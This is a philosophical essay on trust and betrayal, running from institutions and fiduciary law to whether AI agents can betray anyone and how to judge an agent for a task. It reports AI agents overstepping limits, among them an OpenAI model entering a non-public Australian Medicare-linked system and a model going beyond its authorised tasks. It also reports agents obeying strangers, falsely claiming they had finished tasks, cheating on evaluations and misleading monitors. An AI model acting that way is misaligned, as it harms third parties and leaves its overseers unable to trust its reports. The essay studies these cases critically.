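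Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020), think institutions should supply evidence that they can be trusted. They start from Jones's 2012 account and add that an institution should be able to signal its competence and responsiveness reliably to the people who might depend on it. Friends do this by laughing or grieving together, and small communities do it through gossip. A ministry can't share emotions with millions of people, but it can build a reputation, though insisting on its own good intentions will do little to help. In an experiment on storing carbon dioxide underground, people trusted organisations less when the arguments they gave didn't fit their presumed motives, as when a company gave environmental arguments.

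Alfano and Huijts recommend giving the people affected a real say in decisions, answering the questions they actually have, and appointing a wider range of people to senior posts. They cite an experiment in which trust in the decision-makers rose when industry and environmental groups both had a say, but not when only one did.

Signals like these can also mislead. In another experiment Alfano and Huijts describe, people trusted what a journalist told them about genetically modified apples more if the journalist shared their opinion of voice-controlled cash machines, a largely unrelated topic. Alfano and Huijts want to increase trust only where an institution deserves it. They think distrust is often reasonable, especially among people whom an institution has neglected or betrayed before.

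### Duties to strangers

A patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious can't know anything about the doctor who treats her. When she wakes up, she still knows roughly what she can demand of him, because he took on duties to all his patients when he became a doctor. Roles like this let people trust strangers with important things. They also help explain Israel's example of the foreign police. A tourist may know nothing about the officers, but he knows roughly what police ought to do, so he has something definite to trust them with, whether or not that trust is wise.

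Professions try to make this kind of trust safer. Hawley mentions self-regulating professional bodies, which are supposed to keep out people who aren't competent. But a group can make its members less trustworthy, for example by rewarding those who put loyalty to colleagues above their duties to outsiders.

The law enforces some of these duties. Fiduciary law covers people who must act for someone else's benefit, such as trustees, solicitors and company directors. Goodwill theories of trust like Baier's have influenced writing on fiduciary law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. American company law separates a director's duty of care, which requires reasonable attention to the company's business, from the duty of loyalty, which requires putting the company's interests before the director's own. A director who approves a disastrous takeover without reading the papers may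 breach the duty of care. A director who approves it because they secretly own shares in the other company breaches the duty of loyalty.

English courts treat loyalty as the duty that makes someone a fiduciary. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a solicitor carelessly and wrongly told a mortgage lender that a couple buying a house had no other borrowing. The couple stopped paying, and the lender lost money when it sold the house. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitor had been careless but hadn't breached his fiduciary duty. Lord Justice Millett said that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" isn't unfaithful.

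Disloyalty in law, like betrayal, doesn't have to cause a loss. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child couldn't have renewed it. People can also excuse carelessness in advance more easily than disloyalty. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, lets a company exempt its directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty. The parents who lent their son the car made much the same distinction when they allowed for a scratch on the door but not for his renting the car out.

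The legal duty of loyalty doesn't match trust exactly. An honest trustee who makes an unauthorised profit while trying to help can breach the duty, though few people would call him a traitor. The law also doesn't impose the duty everywhere that people trust. A bank that holds your deposit normally owes you the money but has no duty of loyalty to you, and a bank that sells you a bond without advising you may, like a shopkeeper, not be your fiduciary. You can sue the bank for fraud if it lies about the bond, but customers may expect more of their bank than honest selling.

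### When checking damages trust

These duties do little good unless someone checks that people fulfil them, but some ways of checking make things worse. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, which contains excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, begins with Confucius's advice that a ruler who must give up weapons, food or trust should give up trust last. She thought Britain's attempts to restore trust were damaging it. BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002) quotes her complaint that "ever more stringent forms of control" made public-sector workers account for themselves in excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail.

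Inspectors can't easily measure good teaching, so they count exam passes. A school then has a reason to steer its pupils towards easier subjects, and its teachers have less time for anything that doesn't raise the count. Parents who notice this have a new reason for distrust. Bennett summarises the objection that monitoring can give institutions an incentive to be dishonest, and adds Nguyen's point that it can discourage valuable work that is hard to justify to the public.

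O'Neill still wanted professionals to be accountable, but to people with enough time and experience to judge their real work, who would also leave them room to do it. A former inspector who introduced the BBC Radio 4 programme disagreed and defended the culture of accountability. The bond case supports the inspector, because customers couldn't find out what the managers knew about the bond, but someone with access to the bank's files could have.

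Suppose the bank never sells a bad bond, but only because it fears that inspectors would catch it and fine it. Its customers are then like those in Baier's guarded shop, who are safe but no longer trust. Hawley's argument suggests that we need nothing more from a bank. Bennett thinks something would be missing, because he would prefer a political party to keep its promises out of commitment than out of fear of the voters. A practical reason to agree with him about parties is that they have to make many decisions their manifestos don't cover. A bank that only processes payments has much less discretion, so its customers could reasonably settle for reliability.

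### Motive, memory, responsibility and remedy

Even if institutions can betray people, we should judge them differently from people, partly because we learn about their motives differently. If a friend lets you down, you may never be sure why. An institution may leave written evidence, and a memo telling staff to sell the bond to pensioners is better evidence of a motive than most of us ever get about a friend. But people in different departments may have different aims, so there may be no single reason for what the institution did.

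Institutions also outlast the people in them. A bank can keep a promise that a manager made before he died, and a community can reasonably distrust a company for what it did before any of its current staff joined. But when staff leave, an institution can lose knowledge that a friend would remember. If an official agrees to give you more time because your mother is ill and then changes jobs, her successor may know only that your form is late.

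Responsibility is harder to assign in an institution. The friend who let you oversleep did it alone. Dozens of people may have helped to design, approve and sell the bond, and most of them knew only part of what was going on, so each person's share of the blame can be small even if the harm is enormous.

The remedies differ as well. A friend can be sorry, but the person who apologises for a bank often had nothing to do with the harm. Bennett mentions Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess's suggestion that companies are capable of something that works like guilt. Even if this is wrong, a bank can take steps your friend can't, such as replacing its managers, scrapping the bonuses that encouraged them and opening its files to outsiders. Those changes are a better guide to whether you should go back to the bank than the sincerity of its apology.

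### The definition most used in studies of technology

Workplace researchers need a definition of trust that they can measure, and Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman offered one in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party.

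In their model, this willingness depends on how trusting someone is in general and on three judgments about the other party. Ability means having the skills the task requires. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The crash should lower your opinion of the bank's ability, while the bond should lower your opinion of its benevolence and integrity, so the model draws much the same distinction as fiduciary law does between care and loyalty.

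In the model, trust also differs from prediction and from taking a risk. A boss who always punishes people for bringing her bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make anyone more willing to bring it. You can be willing to depend on a bank without ever opening an account there.

The model was easy to use in studies of technology because it refers to a "party", which needn't be a person, and because researchers can turn each of the three judgments into survey questions. Researchers studying online shopping asked customers whether a website's owner was competent, was honest and cared about them. Others adapted the three judgments to suit machines. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See related them to an automated system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. In 2011, Harrison McKnight and colleagues instead asked people about software's functionality,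 reliability and helpfulness.

The model leaves out what the trusted party owes the truster. A confidence trickster may be willing to be vulnerable to his victim because he judges her rich, kind and honest, so by this definition he trusts her. In the model, a failure is also new information, which the truster uses to revise her judgments before the next decision. That helps predict whether a customer will go back to the bank that sold her the bond, but it doesn't help decide whether the bank wronged her.

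## Whether an AI agent can betray anyone

The definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman offered lets researchers study trust in software without asking whether software could wrong anyone. Many philosophers think it couldn't, and that people therefore can't trust it either. Their argument runs like this:

1. You can trust only a party that could betray you.
2. A party could betray you only if it had motives towards you, was responsible for what it did, or could make commitments to you.
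3. AI systems have no motives towards anyone, aren't responsible for what they do, and can't make commitments.
4. So you can rely on AI systems, but you can't trust them.

The standard version comes from the philosopher Mark Ryan, who objects in *In AI We Trust* (2020) to guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. The group wanted everything involved in an AI system to be trustworthy, including the technology itself. Ryan accepts calling people and organisations trustworthy, but he thinks that applying the word to the technology makes machines seem human and helps companies avoid responsibility for them.

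### Ryan's argument

Ryan defines trust by five conditions. If you trust someone to do something, you are confident that they will do it, you believe they are competent to do it, and you are vulnerable to what they do. You also think they have a suitable motive for doing it, and you may feel betrayed if they don't.

An AI system can satisfy the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. Passengers may feel confident that a self-driving car will take them home, engineers can make it competent to do so, and the passengers are vulnerable if it crashes. According to theories that treat trust as an estimate of risk, these conditions are enough for trust. Ryan calls these "rational" accounts, and he thinks they describe only reliance. In an example of Nancy Potter's, for instance, a sexist employer treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions, and rational accounts imply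 that the women can trust him.

Ryan illustrates the condition about betrayal with Herman Tavani's story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani needs to rush his wife to hospital and tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since its program left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan agrees, and adds that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

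The example is less clear than it looks, because a human chauffeur who refused to run the light might not have betrayed Tavani either. He would have had a good reason, like Faulkner's friend who wouldn't hand over her car keys. The robot's lack of freedom is also a weak excuse if people could lack freedom too. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* that we would have no reason to give up resentment even if we learned that prior causes fixed everything people do. On his view, people are exempt from resentment for more particular reasons, such as being a child.

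Ryan's comparison with a dog is more useful. He says that if you leave your dog at home and it tears up the couch, you can be disappointed, but you wouldn't normally feel betrayed. Yet a dog has feelings, and probably something like goodwill towards its owner. If Ryan is right, feelings aren't enough to make betrayal possible. The dog seems unable to betray you because it isn't responsible for what it does.

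Ryan limits his argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and in 2020 he called anything more general speculative. That limit now looks dated, since AI agents can search the web, write code and operate other software. But handling more kinds of task only makes a system more competent, and Ryan never denied that AI could be competent. Whether his conclusion still holds depends on motives, responsibility and commitments, which have to be considered separately.

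### Motives

Ryan interprets goodwill, in Baier's account and Jones's early one, as requiring feelings. He argues that nothing matters to a system that can't feel, so it can't care about the person who depends on it, even if engineers program it to act as if it does.

*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), partly supports him. They write that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and affect, and only imitate traits such as supportiveness. They see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences, though they add that nobody understands experience very well.

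But Chai and Railton describe agency without requiring feeling, as a combination of seven capacities: representing the world and one's own state, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without much outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A robotic vacuum cleaner has some of them, and an agent built on a large language model has more. For example, if you ask such an agent to buy you a cinema ticket, it might check what is showing, read reviews, consider which films you usually like, and pay for a seat, without you listing these steps.

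Unlike an alarm clock, this agent selects actions for the sake of a goal. That isn't goodwill, if goodwill means caring about you, but the view Jones adopted in 2012 requires only that the trusted party treat your dependence as a reason to act. To meet that condition, the agent would have to represent the fact that you depend on it and give this fact some weight in its choices. To betray you, it would have to recognise your dependence and give it too little weight. Chai and Railton think that AI agents could in principle learn to recognise harms and benefits to other people and take them into account. They also report that researchers disagree about whether today's large models represent other people's thoughts or only behave as if they do.

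A language model's misleading outputs make it dangerous to rely on, but they don't show that it can betray anyone. Chai and Railton mention models that gave misleading information when people tried to monitor them, and they say this wasn't accidental, because it made the models seem to pass tests. Even so, they put "deceptive" in inverted commas. A model could learn which outputs pass a test without representing the testers as people who rely on it, much as a cuckoo's egg fools a reed warbler without anyone intending it.

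### Responsibility

On accounts like Walker's, trusting someone involves holding them to what they ought to do. Ryan infers that the trusted party must be able to understand what you entrusted to it and must be an appropriate target of blame. He thinks AI systems don't meet these conditions. He also has a practical worry about who takes responsibility for what they do. Some writers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because its makers don't fully control it. Ryan replies that somebody has to be responsible, and that it would be absurd for a car company to excuse a crash by saying that the car made its own decisions.

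This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it doesn't show that a machine could never be responsible too. When a bank clerk steals from a customer, the clerk and the bank may both be responsible for the theft.

Chai and Railton suggest how AI agents might be accountable without having minds like ours. They compare these agents to companies and public institutions, which pursue goals of their own, outlive their members, and follow or break rules. Courts and regulators can fine a company or break it up without first deciding whether it has a unified psyche or moral emotions. Chai and Railton think the law could hold AI agents accountable in much the same sense.

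The comparison is a problem for Ryan, who accepts that people may be able to trust organisations. If an organisation can be trustworthy in its own right, then trustworthiness doesn't require feelings, and he needs another reason to exclude AI. If trusting an organisation is really trusting the people in it, his argument avoids this problem, but he has to side with Hawley on whether a bank can betray its customers.

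A fine affects a company because it owns money and its shareholders mind losing it, but an AI agent normally owns nothing, so the fine would fall on whoever runs it. The developer could retrain the agent or switch it off, but that seems more like repairing a car than punishing a driver. Chai and Railton reply, in effect, that AI agents will need freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals, so people will have something to take away. But a chess program also needs computing power to win, and few people would call unplugging it a punishment.

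Legal accountability wouldn't be enough to make an AI agent capable of betrayal. Hawley and Bennett could agree that a regulator should fine BP for the oil spill and still disagree about whether BP itself is something people can trust, rather than only rely on.

Chai and Railton also compare training AI agents to bringing up children. The comparison fits Strawson's view of children, whom we gradually stop excusing as they come to understand what they are doing. From the age of three or four, children start to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. If AI agents developed a similar ability to judge for themselves, we would have less reason to excuse them. But Chai and Railton warn that giving AI agents more autonomy is risky because, unlike children, they don't inherit social dispositions that evolution favoured.

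### Commitments

Commitment may be the easiest condition for an AI agent to meet, because Hawley doesn't require any particular motive behind a commitment. Suppose an assistant tells you it will check your tax return tonight and email you if anything is missing. A human bookkeeper who told you this would have committed herself.

A sceptic will say that the assistant has only produced the words people use to make commitments. To commit yourself, you have to understand that others may now hold you to what you said, and a parrot that says "I promise" doesn't understand that. Unlike a parrot, the assistant can also set a reminder, run the check and send the email. Doing so on time doesn't show that it treats its statement as binding, because it may only be carrying out a stored instruction, as a thermostat does when it follows its settings.

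It is also unclear who would have made the promise. Chai and Railton regard the unity of the self in AI agents as an unsolved problem. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and may replace the model before the promise is due. The promise could still be kept. A bank can keep a promise made by a manager who has since died, because it has records, staff who consult them, and laws that treat the promise as the bank's own. An assistant might have the records, but people are likely to treat its promise as the company's. If it promises to check your tax return but never does, and you have to pay a penalty, you will complain to the firm that sold it.

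### Contracts and functions

Some writers reject the first premise, that you can trust only a party that could betray you. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) explain trust in AI in terms of contracts, an idea they take partly from Hawley. A contract can be any explicit or implicit understanding about what a system will do, for instance that it will be accurate or won't discriminate. You trust a system to keep a contract if you believe it can and you accept being vulnerable to what it does. The system is trustworthy if it really can keep the contract.

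Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI system "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic tool, and a researcher secretly makes its predictions worse. If the doctors trust it less after using it for a while, their trust was at least partly a response to its predictions. If they trust it just as much, perhaps because it has an attractive screen, their trust was unwarranted even before the change, when the tool worked well.

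People can trust AI systems in this sense. Ryan could answer that this is a rational account of trust, so Jacovi and colleagues have only renamed reliance. They prefer "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems but not to stools, and can feel betrayed when those systems fail them. However, Jacovi and colleagues agree that the systems have no real intentions, so they explain why people feel betrayed without showing that the feeling is justified.

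Their definition also works better for simple systems than for agents. One of their examples is a model that scores loan applicants. If it can tell good borrowers from bad ones, it normally does so whenever someone runs it. But an agent that can choose between methods might be capable of keeping a contract and still not keep it. If an agent is capable of leaving your private files alone, you would still want to know whether it will, which is close to asking whether a person is willing as well as competent.

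Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp distinguish trustworthiness from reliability but deny that the difference depends on goodwill. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they think of trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. A system's design function is what its designers intended it to do. The system can also have an etiological function, which comes from a history of doing something successfully. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by doing so. On this account, an AI system strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function is as trustworthy as it can be. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it.

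This account avoids the difficulty about feelings and explains why we say that a system should have done something. But an alarm clock also has a function, and if it fails to ring, it hasn't done what it was supposed to do, yet you have no one to accuse. So a normative expectation that comes from a function doesn't by itself give you grounds for complaint against the thing that failed. Simion and Kelp might accept this and deny that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, as Jacovi and colleagues do.

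An agent's functions can also conflict. Suppose a company wants its agent to look for information only in places open to the public, but rewards it in training for every correct answer, whatever its source. The agent then has one function from its design, to find answers by permitted means, and another from what succeeded in training, to find them by any means. On this account the agent is less than fully trustworthy, which seems right. But its fault seems to be a defect, like a badly shaped heart valve, rather than disloyalty.

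In 2022, Georg Starke and colleagues made a related proposal in defence of trust in medical AI. They argued that intentions are present in AI systems in a technically mediated form, so we can ask about a system's intentions as well as its competence and reliability. This brings motives back into the account, but they seem to belong originally to the people who built the system.

### Competence and alignment

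Some people who study AI assistants use "trust" more broadly and divide it into two kinds. Competence trust is trust that an assistant has the skills to do what you expect of it. Alignment trust is trust that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards you, so that the assistant serves your interests and values.

Alignment plays the role here that goodwill plays for Baier, but an assistant can fail to serve your interests without anyone wishing you harm. A developer might train a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople swap advice, and the assistant might then give plausible but dangerous answers that the developer never wanted. Or a developer might build a travel assistant that favours hotels that have paid for special access, while you believe it chooses according to your tastes. Both assistants are misaligned with your interests, but the travel assistant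 is doing what its developer intended, so you would be more inclined to say that its developer had betrayed you.

### Trusting the people behind the system

Ryan thinks we should always look to the people behind the technology. Users of eBay, for example, rely on its website and algorithms, but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Ryan holds that if an AI system's decision harms someone, those who developed or used the system breached that person's trust by not having adequate procedures to prevent the harm. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

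Jacovi and colleagues agree that people can trust developers, but they count this as indirect trust between people, not as trust in AI. The distinction is useful because you might trust a company and still doubt its latest product. Nguyen's climber, for example, worries about her rope but not about its manufacturer.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) includes more people among the trusted parties. It describes trust in AI as trust in the relationships that AI mediates between users and others, including developers, lawmakers and the organisations that put a system into use. On this view, trust grows out of long-term relationships that involve honesty and respect, so passing an audit doesn't make a system trustworthy. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and recommends involving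 communities throughout a system's development. If designers encourage people to rely too heavily on an assistant or become attached to it, and this leads to deception, the designers have violated the norms of these relationships. Calling the assistant untrustworthy could obscure the designers' responsibility.

This is more realistic than looking only at the developer. A patient whose doctor uses a diagnostic tool may never have heard of the company that made it, but she trusts her doctor and the hospital. The drawback is that when people trust many parties, it can be hard to say which one broke that trust, as with the dozens of people who helped sell the bad bond.

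### The Medicare portal

We can test this view against a recent case in Australia. In June 2026, while training and evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had difficulty getting the information and took steps that nobody had authorised. It entered non-public areas of a government system connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had opened patients' medical records.

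OpenAI learned about this in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had work to do "to rebuild trust with the Australian people".

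The inquiry addressed its complaint to the company, as Ryan would expect. The model could perhaps have produced a list of what it had done, and even an apology, but it couldn't have promised new safeguards or answered for the delay. Still, the hearing doesn't prove that only the company could have betrayed anyone, because the inquiry would probably also have wanted to question the company if a human employee had broken into the portal while doing research for OpenAI.

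Betrayal also depends on who had entrusted what to whom. The Australian government hadn't given the agent a task and presumably didn't know the agent existed. OpenAI had given the agent a task and some discretion over how to do it. So if the agent could betray anyone, OpenAI would be the most obvious victim. The agent went beyond what it had been left in charge of, like Baier's babysitter who started painting the nursery.

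The Australians were more like the people in Baier's library, who trust strangers to leave them alone. They could trust OpenAI in this thin sense without having asked it for anything, as they might trust any company not to break into government computers. Amugongo and colleagues' concern for people with limited choice, voice or recourse applies well to them, since an American company had exposed them to the risks of a test that nobody had consulted them about.

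### When the developer didn't intend the act

Kwon called the breach accidental, and the company hadn't authorised what the agent did. It is hard to see how a developer could betray anyone through an act it neither intended nor foresaw. The solicitor in *Mothew*, who did his incompetent best, was careless but not disloyal.

Ryan can answer that a developer's fault lies in its procedures. We should then ask what OpenAI ought to have foreseen and prevented. A company that lets an agent use the internet and run commands can foresee that the agent might look for answers where it has no permission to look. OpenAI needn't have foreseen that its agent would enter this particular portal.

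Developers also have less excuse once they know what their agents can do. By October, OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, the week before the hearing, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack, which real-time monitoring had enabled it to do within 48 hours. OpenAI responded much faster this time, but it could no longer say that nobody had imagined such a hack.

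If OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, Australians could reasonably say the company had let them down, but "betrayed" would still be a strong word for carelessness. The word is easier to defend for the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks while the Australian government didn't. According to KBC, Kwon said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. If so, they were probably thoughtless rather than disloyal. If they had kept quiet to protect the company's reputation, their silence would have been much more like that of the friend who knew you were depending on her and let you sleep.

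On Hawley's account, the question is whether OpenAI had a commitment to report the breach. Any company arguably takes on an implicit commitment to do so when it tests something that could damage other people's property. But Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions, and that a framework for mandatory disclosure would set clear expectations. If Australia adopted one, people would not have to argue about implicit commitments if there were another breach.

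The view that we trust the developer can therefore cover acts that the developer never intended, as long as we can find a human failure before or after the act, but sometimes there may be none. Suppose a developer takes every precaution that experts recommend, its agent still does something that surprises all of them, and the developer reports it within the hour. The law might make the developer pay for the damage, but it would be unfair to say that the developer had betrayed anyone. Ryan can accept this, because people also have accidents with well-made cars. But an agent that is blocked can look for another way to reach its goal, which a car with faulty brakes can't do. People who think this makes the agent more than a machine will feel that nobody has answered for its choice of method.

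### What would change the verdict

On accounts like Baier's, which treat trust as reliance on another's goodwill, an AI agent could betray someone only if it could care about people. Expressions of concern, however convincing, wouldn't show that it cared, because a model that learns from human writing can reproduce them whether or not it feels anything. To show that it did, we would need to know much more about what produces feelings in people and animals, and then find something similar in the agent.

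Jones's 2012 account might lead to a different verdict sooner, because researchers could test some of what it requires. They could check whether an agent takes more care when it learns that someone depends on the result, in situations unlike its training and when it has no sign that anyone is watching. If it did, it would at least behave like someone who treats dependence as a reason to take care. If an agent usually responded this way and then knowingly disregarded a person who depended on it, it would be much more plausible to say that it had betrayed that person than to say that an alarm clock had betrayed its owner.

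On Holton's account, trust depends on the truster's attitude, and some people may already be ready to feel betrayed by an AI agent. That feeling would be justified only if the agent were responsible for what it did. Evidence of responsibility might include the ability to explain its actions truthfully, to recognise fair criticism and dispute unfair criticism, and to change its behaviour because it accepted a criticism, without anyone retraining it.

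On Hawley's account, whether an AI agent can betray anyone depends partly on how people decide to treat it. If the law let AI agents own property, sign contracts in their own names and pay damages out of their own funds, it would be easier to say they had commitments. People who doubt that companies can betray anyone would have the same doubts about these agents. On Stout's account, an agent would also have to owe someone loyalty. If your accounting agent secretly passed your figures to a competitor, it would look like a traitor, but you would first want to know whether someone had told it to pass them on.

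Jacovi and colleagues think people can trust AI systems without AI first acquiring feelings or legal rights, and so do Simion and Kelp. They would judge a particular system untrustworthy if it couldn't keep its contract or wasn't disposed to fulfil its functions.

The view that trust in an AI agent is really trust in its developer would be harder to defend if the agent kept working after the developer had closed down, or after strangers had altered it so much that the developer could no longer answer for it. If nobody else had taken responsibility for the agent, people it harmed could complain only to the agent itself, and would have to decide whether there was any point in doing so.

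## How to judge an AI agent for a given task

You can decide whether to give an AI agent a job without first settling whether it could betray you. Suppose Helen, who keeps the books for the building firm, is retiring, and her employer wonders whether an AI agent could take over paying the suppliers. He has to find out much the same things about the agent whether he thinks it could betray him, as a colleague could, or only fail, as a clock could. Knowing the difference between trust and reliability still helps him remember that a good record can have several causes, some of which may be missing once the agent starts working for him.

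### Calibrated reliance

Engineers asked when to rely on machines long before AI agents existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how people use systems such as autopilots. It defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Like Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, this one covers machines as well as people.

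Lee and See wanted people's trust in machines to be well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machines can do. Sometimes that requires trusting them less. When the automatic navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But in some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

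They added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if it changes a lot when the system's capability changes a lot. It has poor resolution if a manager feels much the same about a system that fails one time in five and one that fails one time in five hundred. Trust is specific if it follows the capability of each function and adjusts as circumstances change. Helen's employer would show specificity if he let the agent match invoices to orders but not negotiate with suppliers, or if he watched it more closely in the week the firm changed banks.

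Researchers who study AI agents still have this aim. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, write that designers should seek appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when people's judgments and reliance match a system's actual capability under the conditions they encounter.

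This is harder to measure than to define. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically vary a tool's trustworthiness and see how much people rely on it. They often use the number of the tool's predictions that people follow as a measure of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. But people can rely on something they don't trust, like the customers who went on buying food in Baier's poisoned shop. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that the trust people report in AI systems can also differ from how much they rely on them.

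Counting accepted predictions also suits older tools better than agents. People can accept or reject each prediction a tool makes, but they may delegate a job to an agent once and leave it to take forty steps. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday jobs such as booking flights and paying online. Both the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well calibrated people's trust was. People easily misjudge an agent whose plan looks plausible but contains subtle errors.

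Lee and See's diagram of calibration compares trust with capability. When an agent chooses its own methods, how far to trust it depends on more than capability. Helen's employer also needs to know whether the agent will keep to the job he gives it, whose interests it will serve when his differ from someone else's, and whether it will work the same way when nobody checks.

### Competence at this task

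A high score on a general bookkeeping test would be a poor guide to how the agent will handle this firm's invoices, some of which are photographs of handwritten notes. The employer should try it on last year's invoices, for which he already knows the right answers.

A person judging an agent should also decide how they will use it, because that changes what they need to know. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that fixes a bug in a program. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, she mainly needs evidence that the agent's fixes are usually correct and fit the surrounding code, and she will probably catch the bad ones. If the agent installs the fix without review, a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails in use. In that case, she needs to know how much damage such a mistake could do and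 whether the agent behaves consistently, since it will make later decisions alone too.

The same is true of an agent that prepares payments for approval and an agent that makes them. The employer can't judge from a failure rate alone which mistakes he can afford. An agent that overpays 20 invoices in 1,000 by £10 each costs him £200, while an agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 costs him £50,000 if that mistake is sending that sum to a fraudster.

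It can also be unclear what to count as a failure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't regard these figures as robust.

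If you count cheated attempts as successes, you measure how often the model produces a result that passes. To measure how often it does the intended task, you have to count them as failures. Helen's employer faces the same choice if the agent can't find a missing £300 and invents an entry to make the accounts balance. The accounts would pass a quick check, but he should treat this as worse than an ordinary failure, because if the agent had stopped, he would at least know that £300 was missing.

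### Staying within what you entrusted

The invented entry is a failure because the employer never allowed the agent to make entries up. An agent can be good at its job and still go beyond the task you gave it, as Baier's babysitter did by painting the nursery.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly for this reason. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

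Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the same model had improved on "model laziness", where a model stops before a task is complete, but that Jain found it difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within permitted limits. This is a good reason to test scope separately from competence. The persistence that gets an agent past a broken web page can also take it past a deliberate limit, and a test that counted only finished tasks might have recorded the added persistence as an improvement.

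OpenAI ran these tests itself. The news reports show that the company thought the problem serious enough to give up a launch, but not how often the model overstepped.

Independent researchers have published more detail about other agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner, who controlled it. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. One agent was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed they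 hadn't.

An agent that obeys strangers would be a serious problem for Helen's employer. Suppliers will write to it every day, and sooner or later an impostor will write to say that a supplier's bank details have changed. The employer should find out what the agent does with such a message before he lets it pay anyone. He should also check the bank account as well as the agent's report of what it paid.

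The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* don't give a failure rate, because researchers trying to break a system need only one success to show a weakness. The paper also describes attempts that didn't work, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. Developers have released newer models since then.

Most of the time, these agents asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. Shapira and colleagues think the agents could carry out well-defined parts of a task but couldn't reliably recognise when something was beyond their competence and hand it back. An agent like this may interrupt you about trivial matters but fail to ask about a decision you wanted to make yourself.

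You can't solve this by making the agent ask about everything. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that organises someone's week. The person would be annoyed if it asked permission to move a routine appointment, but alarmed if it cancelled an important meeting without asking. People need a way to tell an agent which decisions need their approval, and they often haven't worked this out beforehand.

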